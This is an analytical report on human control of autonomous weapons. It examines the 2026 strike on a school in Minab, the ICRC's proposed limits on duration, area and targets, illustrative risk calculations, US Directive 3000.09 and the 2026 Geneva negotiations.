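On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182 or more.

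The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to people briefed on the inquiry, officers at U.S. Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The change in the site's use was neither recent nor hidden, as the accounts of Bloomberg and of Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* make clear:

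| Year | What was visible or known |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building and the base in one compound |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school |
| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst records changes to the site, in a system not connected to the main targeting database |
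| 2026 | The main database still lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |

The school also had a website, according to Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. The strike could hit civilians without any important change after the launch. A Tomahawk takes roughly 40 minutes to fly 600 kilometres. Operators can redirect newer versions in flight, but that would have helped only if someone had realised in that time that the target was a school.

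Old records are especially dangerous in a large campaign. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. As an illustration, if 1% of the buildings on a list of 1,000 changed from military to civilian use each year, about 96 records would be wrong after ten years without a check (1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)). If analysts had checked every record within the past year, at most about 10 would be wrong, and if within the past month, at most about one.

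### Did people miss a warning or ignore one?

Published accounts give two explanations of why nobody caught the mistake. According to Bloomberg, some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. They expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why they expected this. If the account is right, this was automation bias, specifically an error of omission.

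CNN reported, according to a summary by Straight Arrow News, that the Pentagon's targeting databases marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

Both accounts could be true, but they would call for different remedies. A warning in one database might never have appeared on the screen of an officer using Maven, or a commander might have dismissed warnings that junior staff never saw. Better software might help someone who never received a warning, but it would do little if a commander had received one and decided to go ahead.

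People had classified the site as a base years earlier, and neither account says that AI mistook the school for one. The Pentagon's databases kept that classification, which then went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That does not fully address the officials' complaint, which is about how much people relied on the software.

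Maven also cut some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, which could have given staff more time to check doubtful targets. But the officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalising the lists. Faster preparation does not improve human judgement if commanders use all the time saved to strike more targets.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who specialised in preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one and that no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. These reviews were routine but not compulsory. A reviewer might have mapped the civilians in the area and looked for less risky ways to strike, but it is unclear whether this would have exposed the mistake. If they trusted the same database, they might have studied the homes around the compound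 without checking the building itself.

### Was it feasible to check?

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The facts reported so far support this. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. As a hypothetical example, if checking a target against recent satellite images took 30 minutes, a team of 20 could check 1,000 targets in 25 hours of work each. Checking only the records that the databases had marked as outdated would have taken less time.

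Planners had a military reason to hurry, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond. But the United States chose when to begin, whereas the Vincennes crew had only minutes to judge an aircraft coming towards them. The ICRC's argument about weapons that are too fast for anyone to intervene also applies to schedules. An attacker who chooses a timetable that leaves no room for checks has a weak claim that checks were not feasible. Commanders could also have left doubtful targets for the second day.

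A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It said that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. The finding of awareness also depends on who knew about the changes to the site. The 2019 note shows that someone in the American military had noticed them, but not that the commander who approved the strike knew. A commander who dismissed a warning about that record would be easier to call reckless.

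The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The officials' accounts, in which the target came from an old list, do not mention this. If the mission is right, planners needed to check both what the building was and whether the commander was still there. The second check would have had to come shortly before the strike, as with the houses in Gaza.

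The Pentagon has not published its own findings on the Iran school strike. KEYT reports that investigators gave them to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures going back years. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. In October, The Straits Times reported that officials intended to withhold the report at least until after the November midterms.

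The general explanation is still fairly well supported, because several news organisations separately found sources who blamed outdated intelligence. The details are less certain, because most of the sources are anonymous and some may want to blame the staff cuts, the software or the commanders. The sources may also have repeated what they heard from the same few investigators, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

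Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. This is a promising use of software, since a computer can compare thousands of records with new images without the lapses in attention a person would have. But nobody has published how many bad targets the feature misses or how often it raises a false alarm, and commanders who override warnings for speed could override these too.

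### Why these wars can't settle whether approval helps

The Minab strike shows that a series of human reviews is not always enough, but it doesn't show that a machine acting alone would have done better. A machine that used the same database and had no instruction to check it would have struck the same school. Comparing the record with a recent image might have stopped the attack, whether a person or a machine did it.

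No public study appears to have compared civilian harm from similar attacks with and without human approval. Even if armed forces released the figures, a simple comparison could mislead, because they are likely to require approval more often where there are more civilians. Here are invented results for two sets of 1,000 strikes, showing how many killed civilians:

| Location | A person approved the target | No person approved the target |
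|---|---|---|
| Cities | 90 of 900 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Open country | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All strikes | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) |

Strikes without approval are more dangerous both in cities and in open country, but they look much safer overall, mainly because most of the approved strikes were in cities. A fair comparison would also have to account for the weapon, the type of target, the age of the information and the number of people nearby.

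As with the earlier cases, the records would also have to cover attacks that people stopped. If an analyst in Gaza rejected a wrong recommendation, or an officer removed a clinic from the target list for Iran, the public would probably never hear of it.

Basic facts about a strike can remain in dispute. The UN mission also attributed a strike on a sports centre in the Iranian town of Lamerd to the United States, and said it killed or injured 22 civilians. U.S. Central Command had said in March that American forces launched no strikes into the town that day. When responsibility for a strike is disputed, investigators will struggle to establish how long someone looked at the target before approving it.

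Congress may force the release of more information about Minab. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give its final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft also seeks its release. The report could show who saw the warnings and why the strike went ahead. To judge how well the whole approval process worked, researchers would also need the records for the other targets struck that day and for any that people removed from the list.

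## Which limits make human involvement more effective?

If American planners had followed a rule against striking any building they had not checked within the past month, someone would probably have noticed the school in Minab before the attack. Such a rule reduces how much can change between the last check and the strike, so it works without better people or machines. Other limits improve the chance that someone will notice a change or stop the weapon in time.

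*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the available limits into three groups. The report came from a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in which experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air.

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect.
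- Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon.
- Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and step in.

The report concludes that most attacks would need all three, in a mix that depends on the weapon, the people using it and the place.

| Limit | Change it guards against | Military cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking only objects that are military by nature | A requisitioned truck or building returns to civilian use | Rules out some lawful targets | Civilians may be beside the target |
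| Short duration | Anything that becomes more likely with time | Less time to find hidden or moving targets | Conditions can change within minutes |
| Small area | Civilian traffic, unfamiliar surroundings | Targets can move out of the area | False satellite signals can lead the weapon astray |
| Cap on the number of strikes | Civilian vehicles arriving in numbers | The weapon can't destroy a large group of targets | The first strike can still be wrong |
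| Excluding civilians | Civilians arriving | Takes troops and can alert the enemy | People miss the warnings or can't leave |
| Supervision | Changes nobody planned for | Staff, training and a working link | Inattention, overload or jamming |
| Power to stop the weapon | Changes someone has noticed | Transmissions that the enemy may detect | The order arrives too late |
| Self-deactivation | Lost link, or a weapon outside its set time or area | The enemy can defeat the weapon by jamming it | The weapon may not detect the problem |

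### Limits set before activation

Besides restricting the type of target, designers can reduce mistaken matches by narrowing the target profile, for example by requiring a particular radar signal as well as a particular shape. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a narrow profile is not enough by itself, because people and objects can gain legal protection without looking any different to a sensor.

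Users can also program a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to gather. The list covers only places that somebody has mapped correctly, so it would not have protected the school in Minab.

Limits on time and area have an advantage over the others because they don't require anyone to predict what will change. A weapon active for ten minutes is unlikely to encounter a refugee convoy, a flood or anything else unusual. These limits reduce a weapon's usefulness most when the targets are mobile and well hidden. Boulanin and colleagues advise that a weapon which must search for a long time needs tighter limits of other kinds, such as a narrower target profile and stricter boundaries.

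A cap on strikes limits the damage from a mistake, though it does not make the first mistake less likely. If ten civilian trucks that match the target profile arrive together, a weapon limited to destroying two vehicles will spare at least eight of them. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions similarly exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must find and strike a single object and be able to deactivate itself.

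### Keeping civilians away

At sea and in the air, armed forces can declare an exclusion zone and broadcast warnings. On land they can use fences, signs and loudspeakers. If these measures keep civilians away, the user is far less likely to hit one by mistake, however poor the weapon is at telling targets apart.

Warnings often fail because they do not reach the right person, as probably happened with the Vincennes crew's radio calls to the airliner. Signs and fences around minefields protected civilians so poorly that most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Keeping civilians away should be easier during an hour-long attack than around a minefield, which can remain dangerous for decades. It is much harder in cities, where residents may have nowhere else to go.

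Warnings also do not relieve attackers of their legal duties. A farmer who ignores a sign is still a civilian.

### Supervision and the power to stop

How much a supervisor can do depends partly on what they see. Live video of a truck and the road around it shows more than the radar symbol the Patriot crew had. Boulanin and colleagues also distinguish between a person who chooses every target, one who picks from a list produced by software, one who approves a single target the software has selected, and one who can only veto a strike. They add that if people rubber-stamp the software's choices, a system that seems to need approval may in fact be an AWS. By that standard, it is doubtful whether the reported 20-second checks in Gaza amounted to real approval.

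Supervision also takes more people than armed forces might like. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

For 20 munitions with one payload each, this formula gives 41 people, whereas the earlier workload example had one supervisor for 20 weapons. The formula may not suit munitions, and too many people can get in each other's way. But its reasoning is sound, because one person can't watch the target, the surroundings and the machine at once.

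Those people also need training. John Hawley, a US Army researcher who studied the Patriot shootdowns, thinks operators must know a weapon's limitations and practise handling unusual failures. Otherwise, he writes, an operator is just "a warm body at the system's control station". Skills fade, so armed forces have to keep paying for this training.

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. For instance, a munition could circle for a minute after finding a target so that someone can look at the target. This would use fuel and might give the target time to escape. It would often be worthwhile against a parked vehicle, but it is impossible against an incoming missile.

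### When the link fails

Jamming can cut a weapon's link to its operator just when conditions are changing, making supervision impossible. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the weapon will do if it loses the link. It could continue the attack, wait for the link to return, fly back or destroy itself.

Making weapons break off their attacks when jammed is safest for civilians, but it lets the enemy stop every such weapon with a jammer. In Ukraine, drone makers added onboard guidance so that attacks could continue through jamming. The armies that gain most from autonomy therefore have the most reason to reject self-deactivation. One compromise would let a weapon finish an attack on a target that a person approved seconds earlier, but not choose a new one.

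Boulanin and colleagues suggest that when one kind of control is weak, others can become more important. These other controls can only partly compensate. A commander who expects jamming can shorten the attack and keep it away from roads, but nobody can respond if something unexpected happens during the attack. Defina argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, which is also an objection to relying on human certification alone.

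### What the ICRC wants states to prohibit

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that would make many of these limits compulsory. It would ban AWS whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban AWS designed or used to target people directly. For all other AWS, the ICRC wants states to:

- allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature
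- limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many strikes it can carry out
- allow its use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- ensure, as far as feasible, that a person can supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, and otherwise require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it

A weapon that continues to learn after activation is the clearest case of an unpredictable weapon, because its user can't know what will trigger it an hour later. The ICRC also thinks AWS that use machine learning, and some swarms, are likely to be unpredictable. That goes too far if it covers every weapon with a trained image recogniser. A model that engineers stopped training before launch and tested thoroughly in one kind of terrain may be predictable there. But the model tested on videos from Ukraine did far worse on one of them than on the others. The effect of this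 ban would therefore depend on how much evidence of predictability states demanded.

The main reason for the ban on targeting people is that a person's legal status can change quickly. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of anti-personnel AWS that cannot recognise surrender or wounds might amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Even with the ban, a weapon aimed at tanks could still kill a crew that is trying to surrender.

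### Would these limits rule out lawful attacks?

The ICRC's limits would forbid a machine to attack requisitioned army trucks, because they are not military by nature, even if the machine could tell them from civilian trucks more reliably than soldiers can. An army that obeyed the limits would therefore give up some attacks that IHL might allow. The army might also use a less accurate weapon instead, which is the danger that Schmitt and Thurnher saw in a complete ban.

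The ICRC replies that weapons treaties also cover weapons that could sometimes be used lawfully, and that states have also weighed a weapon's military usefulness against its risks. Bans on weapons that harm people have not stopped armies from developing similar ones for use against objects. Anti-vehicle mines, for example, remain legal. The ICRC also argues that bans work best when adopted before armies depend on a weapon, as with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

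These precedents show that states can reasonably give up some lawful attacks, but not how many they would give up in this case. That depends on how many they could still carry out by other means. If pilots with working links could carry out 90 of 100 lawful attacks on requisitioned trucks, the limits would prevent 10. If jamming reduced the pilots' share to 40, the limits would prevent 60.

The objection also assumes a machine that can judge how someone is using a truck, and nobody has published good evidence that such a machine exists. An exemption for "capable" machines would leave each state to decide whether its own weapon qualified. So the limit on target types is easy to defend for now, but the requirement that no civilians or civilian objects be present is harder to justify in every case. A single farmhouse at the edge of a large desert could rule out an attack on a radar many kilometres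 away, even if the farmhouse was in no real danger.

### Legal review and realistic testing

Article 36 reviewers judge a new weapon in its normal or expected use, so they need to know where and how the armed forces plan to use it. They might approve a radar-hunting munition for use in open desert under a human supervisor but reject it for use in cities. Boulanin and colleagues want lawyers to take part during design, when engineers can most easily add a clearer screen or a way to stop the weapon.

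Tests should cover the operators as well as the weapon. A user trial with the intended operators can reveal that they do not understand the weapon's behaviour or cannot intervene in time. A realistic trial would include jamming, decoys, bad weather, civilian vehicles that the developers had not prepared for, and tired operators responsible for several weapons.

A weapon that makes no mistakes in testing may still make them in use. If it wrongly strikes a share p of the civilian trucks it meets, its chance of making no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A weapon that spared all 300 civilian trucks in a trial could therefore still have an error rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would require about 3,000 trucks and no mistakes. Even that result would apply only to similar trucks in similar conditions.

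According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how the weapon selects targets. The earlier review's findings may not hold for the new version, because training a model for one kind of change can make it worse at handling another. For example, an update meant to counter new camouflage could make a weapon worse at recognising tractors.

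Armies at war may want to update their software every few weeks, and a full review could take longer. They could shorten the review by keeping a fixed set of difficult tests and repeating it after every update. This would not work for a weapon that learns during an attack, because nobody can test the version that will choose the target.

New surroundings can matter as much as new software. If an army moves an unchanged munition from desert to farmland, the desert tests are weak evidence of how it will perform there.

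The ICRC considers weapon reviews essential but not sufficient. Each state reviews its own weapons, and states disagree about which limits existing law imposes, so two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

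Testing must provide enough confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also show that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Developers must retest a system after it changes, including through machine learning. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapon systems before development and again before use, although some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt.

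The requirement to stay within a set time and area is probably the most useful of these when conditions change. But a weapon that exceeds these limits can break off its attack only if it detects that it has exceeded them, and a false satellite signal from the enemy may prevent it from detecting this.

The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz told reporters when the Pentagon released the revision (Breaking Defense, 2023). Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and also co-wrote the nine-country experiment on automation bias, called the revision "not a major policy change". It added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on development, according to another Breaking Defense article.

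On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new definition should cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. That could bring some software that armed forces now call decision support under the directive's rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress worry the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and human input. The directive is a departmental policy, so the Pentagon can relax it without a vote in Congress.

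Companies can set limits too, but a government may resist them. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### A planned attack on radar vehicles

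Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars before bombers arrive that evening. The radars are mounted on trucks somewhere in a rural area crossed by a main road. The commander plans to send loitering munitions to spend four hours searching a square 10 kilometres on each side. They will dive onto any truck with a tall structure on its back, and nobody will check the targets after launch.

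The radar trucks are military by nature, but the road also carries civilian traffic. All the figures here are invented. Six civilian trucks enter the square every hour, and the munitions strike 5% of them, mostly mobile cranes and drilling rigs, for an average of 0.3 wrongful strikes per hour. Under the arrival model used earlier, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in four hours is 1 − exp(−0.3 × 4), or 70%. The munitions have a 90% chance of finding and destroying any particular radar, and when they find one, there is a 10% chance that civilians are close enough to be hurt.

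On the ICRC's view this would be an indiscriminate attack, since the commander can expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. The commander could improve the plan in four ways:

- **Shorter duration:** the munitions search for one hour instead of four.
- **Smaller area:** they search a square with sides of 5 kilometres in the hills, away from the main road. Only one civilian truck enters per hour, and the chance of civilians near a radar is 2%. Any particular radar has an 80% chance of being inside the square.
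- **Narrower profile:** a truck must also seem to emit the signal of this radar model. The munitions now strike only 0.1% of civilian trucks, perhaps ones that pass close to a transmitting radar. But each radar has only a 60% chance of transmitting long enough for them to recognise it.
- **Late human check:** a person must approve each strike from live video. The link works 75% of the time, and the munition breaks off if it fails. The person rejects 80% of strikes that would hit a civilian truck or endanger civilians near a radar, and also 10% of the strikes that should go ahead.

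With this last change the munition is no longer an AWS, because it can't strike without a person's approval.

| Plan | Chance of striking a civilian truck | Chance of striking a radar, once found, with civilians nearby | Chance of destroying a particular radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 10% | 90% |
| Shorter duration | 26% | 10% | 44% |
| Smaller area | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Narrower profile | 2.4% | 10% | 54% |
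| Late human check | 16% | 1.5% | 56% |
| All four | 0.015% | 0.3% | 29% |

The narrower profile protects civilian trucks more than the other limits do, but it does not protect a family standing beside a real radar. Moving away from the road and adding a human check reduce the risk to both.

A shorter search reduces the risk only if the commander has the road checked before starting another. Four one-hour searches in a row, with no checks in between, carry the same 70% risk as a single four-hour search. If the area is also smaller, a shorter search can be just as likely to find a radar within it, because the munitions can cover a quarter of the area in a quarter of the time.

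The square's position matters more than its size. If the commander made the square smaller but kept it across the main road, all six trucks could still drive through it each hour, although each would spend less time inside.

How well the human check works also depends on what the munition does when the link fails. If the munition struck anyway, 40% of the wrongful strikes would go ahead instead of 15%. If the check were the only change to the plan, the chance of striking a civilian truck would then be 38% instead of 16%.

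The estimated risk with all four changes is probably too low, because the calculation treats the safeguards as independent. The civilian trucks that match the narrow profile may also be the hardest for people to recognise. If the person caught only 20% of them, the risk would be four times as high, though still only 0.06%. The commander's larger problem is that the chance of destroying each radar has fallen to 29%, which puts the bombers in more danger. The commander could send more munitions after a fresh look at the area, use a piloted drone or delay the bombers.

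Suppose shelling begins in a nearby town and 50 civilian trucks an hour take the track through the hills. The chance of striking at least one truck would be 92% with only the shorter duration and smaller area, and about 0.7% with all four changes. But if families stopped to rest beside half of the radars, the munitions would strike 7.5% of the radars they found while civilians were nearby, even with every safeguard in place. A commander who heard about the shelling would have to suspend the attack and reassess it.

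The four changes do little about some other events. The person checking the video may see a crew with their hands up, but not a wounded soldier inside the truck or a family asleep in the house behind it. If the munition takes 20 seconds to strike after approval, someone could walk up to the truck in that time, and the person checking the video would need to still be watching and able to abort. The enemy could also put a radar transmitter on a civilian crane truck, which would then match even the narrow profile, leaving the human check as the only safeguard.

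The video also would not show that the air force had cancelled the bombers, so headquarters would need a quick way to tell whoever was approving the strikes.

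## What have governments agreed about human control?

No treaty on autonomous weapons requires the commander in that example to shorten the search, move it away from the road or have a person check each target. Existing law may lead a careful commander to do these things, but governments disagree about how much that law requires. They have discussed more specific rules in Geneva for over a decade. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons and human control. In November they gave themselves two more years to turn it into an international instrument, which may or may not be legally binding.

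### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols deal with particular weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among those covered so far.

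The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India, and they decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. This gives the major military powers a reason to take part, since nobody can outvote them, and a great deal of power over the wording. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle, a deputy director there, accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress.

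A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. From 2024 to 2026, its task was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments were to write the possible contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. He described the process to a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

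### From the December draft to the September report

The central sentence in the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. GGE is the group's abbreviation, and LAWS stands for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term diplomats use for AWS. "Context-appropriate" means that the form of human involvement can vary with the weapon and the situation. A draft of November 2024 was stricter and would have prohibited using weapons that operate without such control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

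The December draft also listed practical measures that states "should" take. People would assess the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command, and they would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. The weapon would operate only within a defined perimeter and could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Someone would be able to deactivate it in time, or it would destroy or disable itself.

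The group officially adopted its final report on Friday 4 September 2026, although delegates had agreed to stop the clock and finished early on Saturday. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. This comparison relies on accounts from the chair, France, Italy and Human Rights Watch for the final wording, and on the ICRC's account for the target restriction.

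| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly |
| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Manufacture and transfer | States must refrain if a weapon can't comply with IHL, with narrow exceptions | No such paragraph |
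| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission parameters | No significant changes without human intervention | Limits missing |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant modifications | Missing |
| Type of target | "Military objects" only | Restriction gone by the July 2026 draft |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned by name | Added by July 2026, then removed |

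Some of these deletions bear directly on changing conditions. Suppose a commander checks the eastern side of a valley for civilians and sends a munition to search only that side, but it finds more trucks on the western side and moves its search there. Under the December draft, states were to prevent this. France listed limits on such behaviour among the subjects missing from the final report. Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph about mission parameters hours before the adoption, so delegations may have cut or weakened it very late.

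The lack of a rule on modified weapons matters because updates can make a weapon perform worse in some settings. The United States said the group simply needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The omission of the design stage also matters, because that is when engineers decide whether a weapon can receive an order to abort.

### Must control continue during the attack?

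According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked governments in 2025 whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand.

The final report allows indirect control. Italy, which supported the text, welcomed its recognition that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye went further shortly before the report's adoption, saying that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

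The December draft would not have required constant control either. It would have let states choose between a weapon that someone could deactivate in time and one that destroyed or disabled itself, so a state could have used the second kind without anyone monitoring it.

Indirect control may be the only practical kind when a ship is under missile attack, but it is harder to decide when else it is enough. Türkiye and Austria both joined the consensus, yet they could judge the same attack differently. If a commander activates a munition at noon, loses contact with it and learns at two o'clock that refugees are entering the area, Türkiye could say that the commander exercised control by setting the limits at noon. Austria, which says that humans "must always remain in control", could say that control ended when the link failed.

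The change in word order could cause another disagreement. "Human" naturally covers both nouns in "human judgement and control", but the American and Turkish delegates used the phrase "control and human judgement" for the final text, and a government might argue that this wording allows software to supply the control. France, however, said the report reaffirmed that people exercise control over autonomous systems.

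States partly settled which weapons the text covers. The chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A munition that can select its own targets therefore appears to count even if its operator normally approves each one. The chair also distinguished a category of targets, such as tanks, from a specific group that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. The definition covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a category, but seems to exclude one that can only attack the identified group. However, the attackers might have misidentified that group, as NATO pilots did near Djakovica when they mistook a refugee convoy for a military formation. IHL would still apply to such an attack, but the measures in the report would not.

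### Are there limits on time and area, and is involvement enough?

The December draft called on states to limit duration and geographical scope, among other things. It set no maximum for either, so a state could have complied with a limit of two days and an entire province. Still, commanders would have had to choose a limit, and lawyers could have asked them to justify it.

It is unclear whether the adopted report kept this measure. In August the ICRC urged governments to keep the detail in the draft's measures on human control. After the adoption, the chair said that the report specified how people exercise control and included relevant measures. Panama complained that some measures on applying human judgement and control in practice were missing. Neither the chair nor Panama mentioned duration or area.

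It is clearer that governments have not declared human involvement sufficient to make an attack lawful. The December draft called judgement and control "needed", which, like "essential" in the group's 2019 statement, describes a necessary condition. Separate paragraphs limited AWS to uses that comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and prohibited their use if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. Under the draft, an attack that broke those rules would have been unlawful even if an officer had approved it.

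Governments described the final report in similar terms. The United States said the report explained the "necessity" of control and human judgement in upholding compliance. Russia came closest to saying that human control is enough when it called such control an important element that "ensures" compliance, though this wording still allows that other elements may be needed.

### Why predictability matters more when control comes early

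The December draft did not name predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, though it did ask states to ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate a weapon's effects. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that the draft contained all four terms by July 2026. On 3 September the chair kept the terms and added explanations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He acknowledged that some delegations objected because IHL has no agreed terms of this kind and states interpret them differently. Less than two days later, the draft no longer contained the terms.

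A weapon can be reliable on average yet unpredictable in particular conditions. Explainability means that people can find out why the weapon selected a target. Traceability means that they can later reconstruct what it did and identify who was responsible.

Reliability is not enough, because two munitions with the same average error rate can perform differently when the weather changes. In a hypothetical test, each munition wrongly strikes 4% of the civilian vehicles it meets. The first has this error rate in any weather. The second has an error rate of 1% in clear air and 31% in fog, and a tenth of the vehicles appear in fog (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 31% = 4%). If the second munition is launched in clear air and fog rolls in an hour later, it becomes 31 times as likely to strike any civilian vehicle it meets.

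A supervisor with a working link might notice the fog and call off the attack, but a commander who controls the munition only through limits set beforehand must know about its weakness before launching it. A predictability requirement is therefore more necessary when a report accepts indirect control than when it requires supervision, yet governments accepted indirect control and removed the predictability requirement.

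Governments did keep a partial substitute. The chair said the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances". A state that had never tested its munition in fog would struggle to claim it understood those effects. The requirement is a weaker substitute for traceability, because investigators need records after a strike on refugees to establish what the weapon detected, whether anyone received a warning and whether the commander could have stopped it.

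The objection to the four terms also has some force. A lawyer cannot tell from the word "predictable" whether an error rate of 1% is acceptable, and states would probably have disagreed about that. But "excessive" in the proportionality rule is similarly imprecise, and armed forces have applied that rule for decades. In the ICRC's view, the July wording expressed the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks in practical terms. Removing that wording leaves the ban in place but lets each state decide what evidence of predictability to demand.

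### What the different governments want

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to legally binding international rules. Their reasons overlap, but they approached the September report differently.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions. It also argued that these weapons could significantly reduce the harm caused by war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. This would let states adapt control to weapons as different as a naval gun and a long-range drone, but it would also let them choose weak control.

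The United States was more positive about the report and asked for further work on how existing law applies. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It had also sought flexibility on human judgement, which its own Directive 3000.09 allows.

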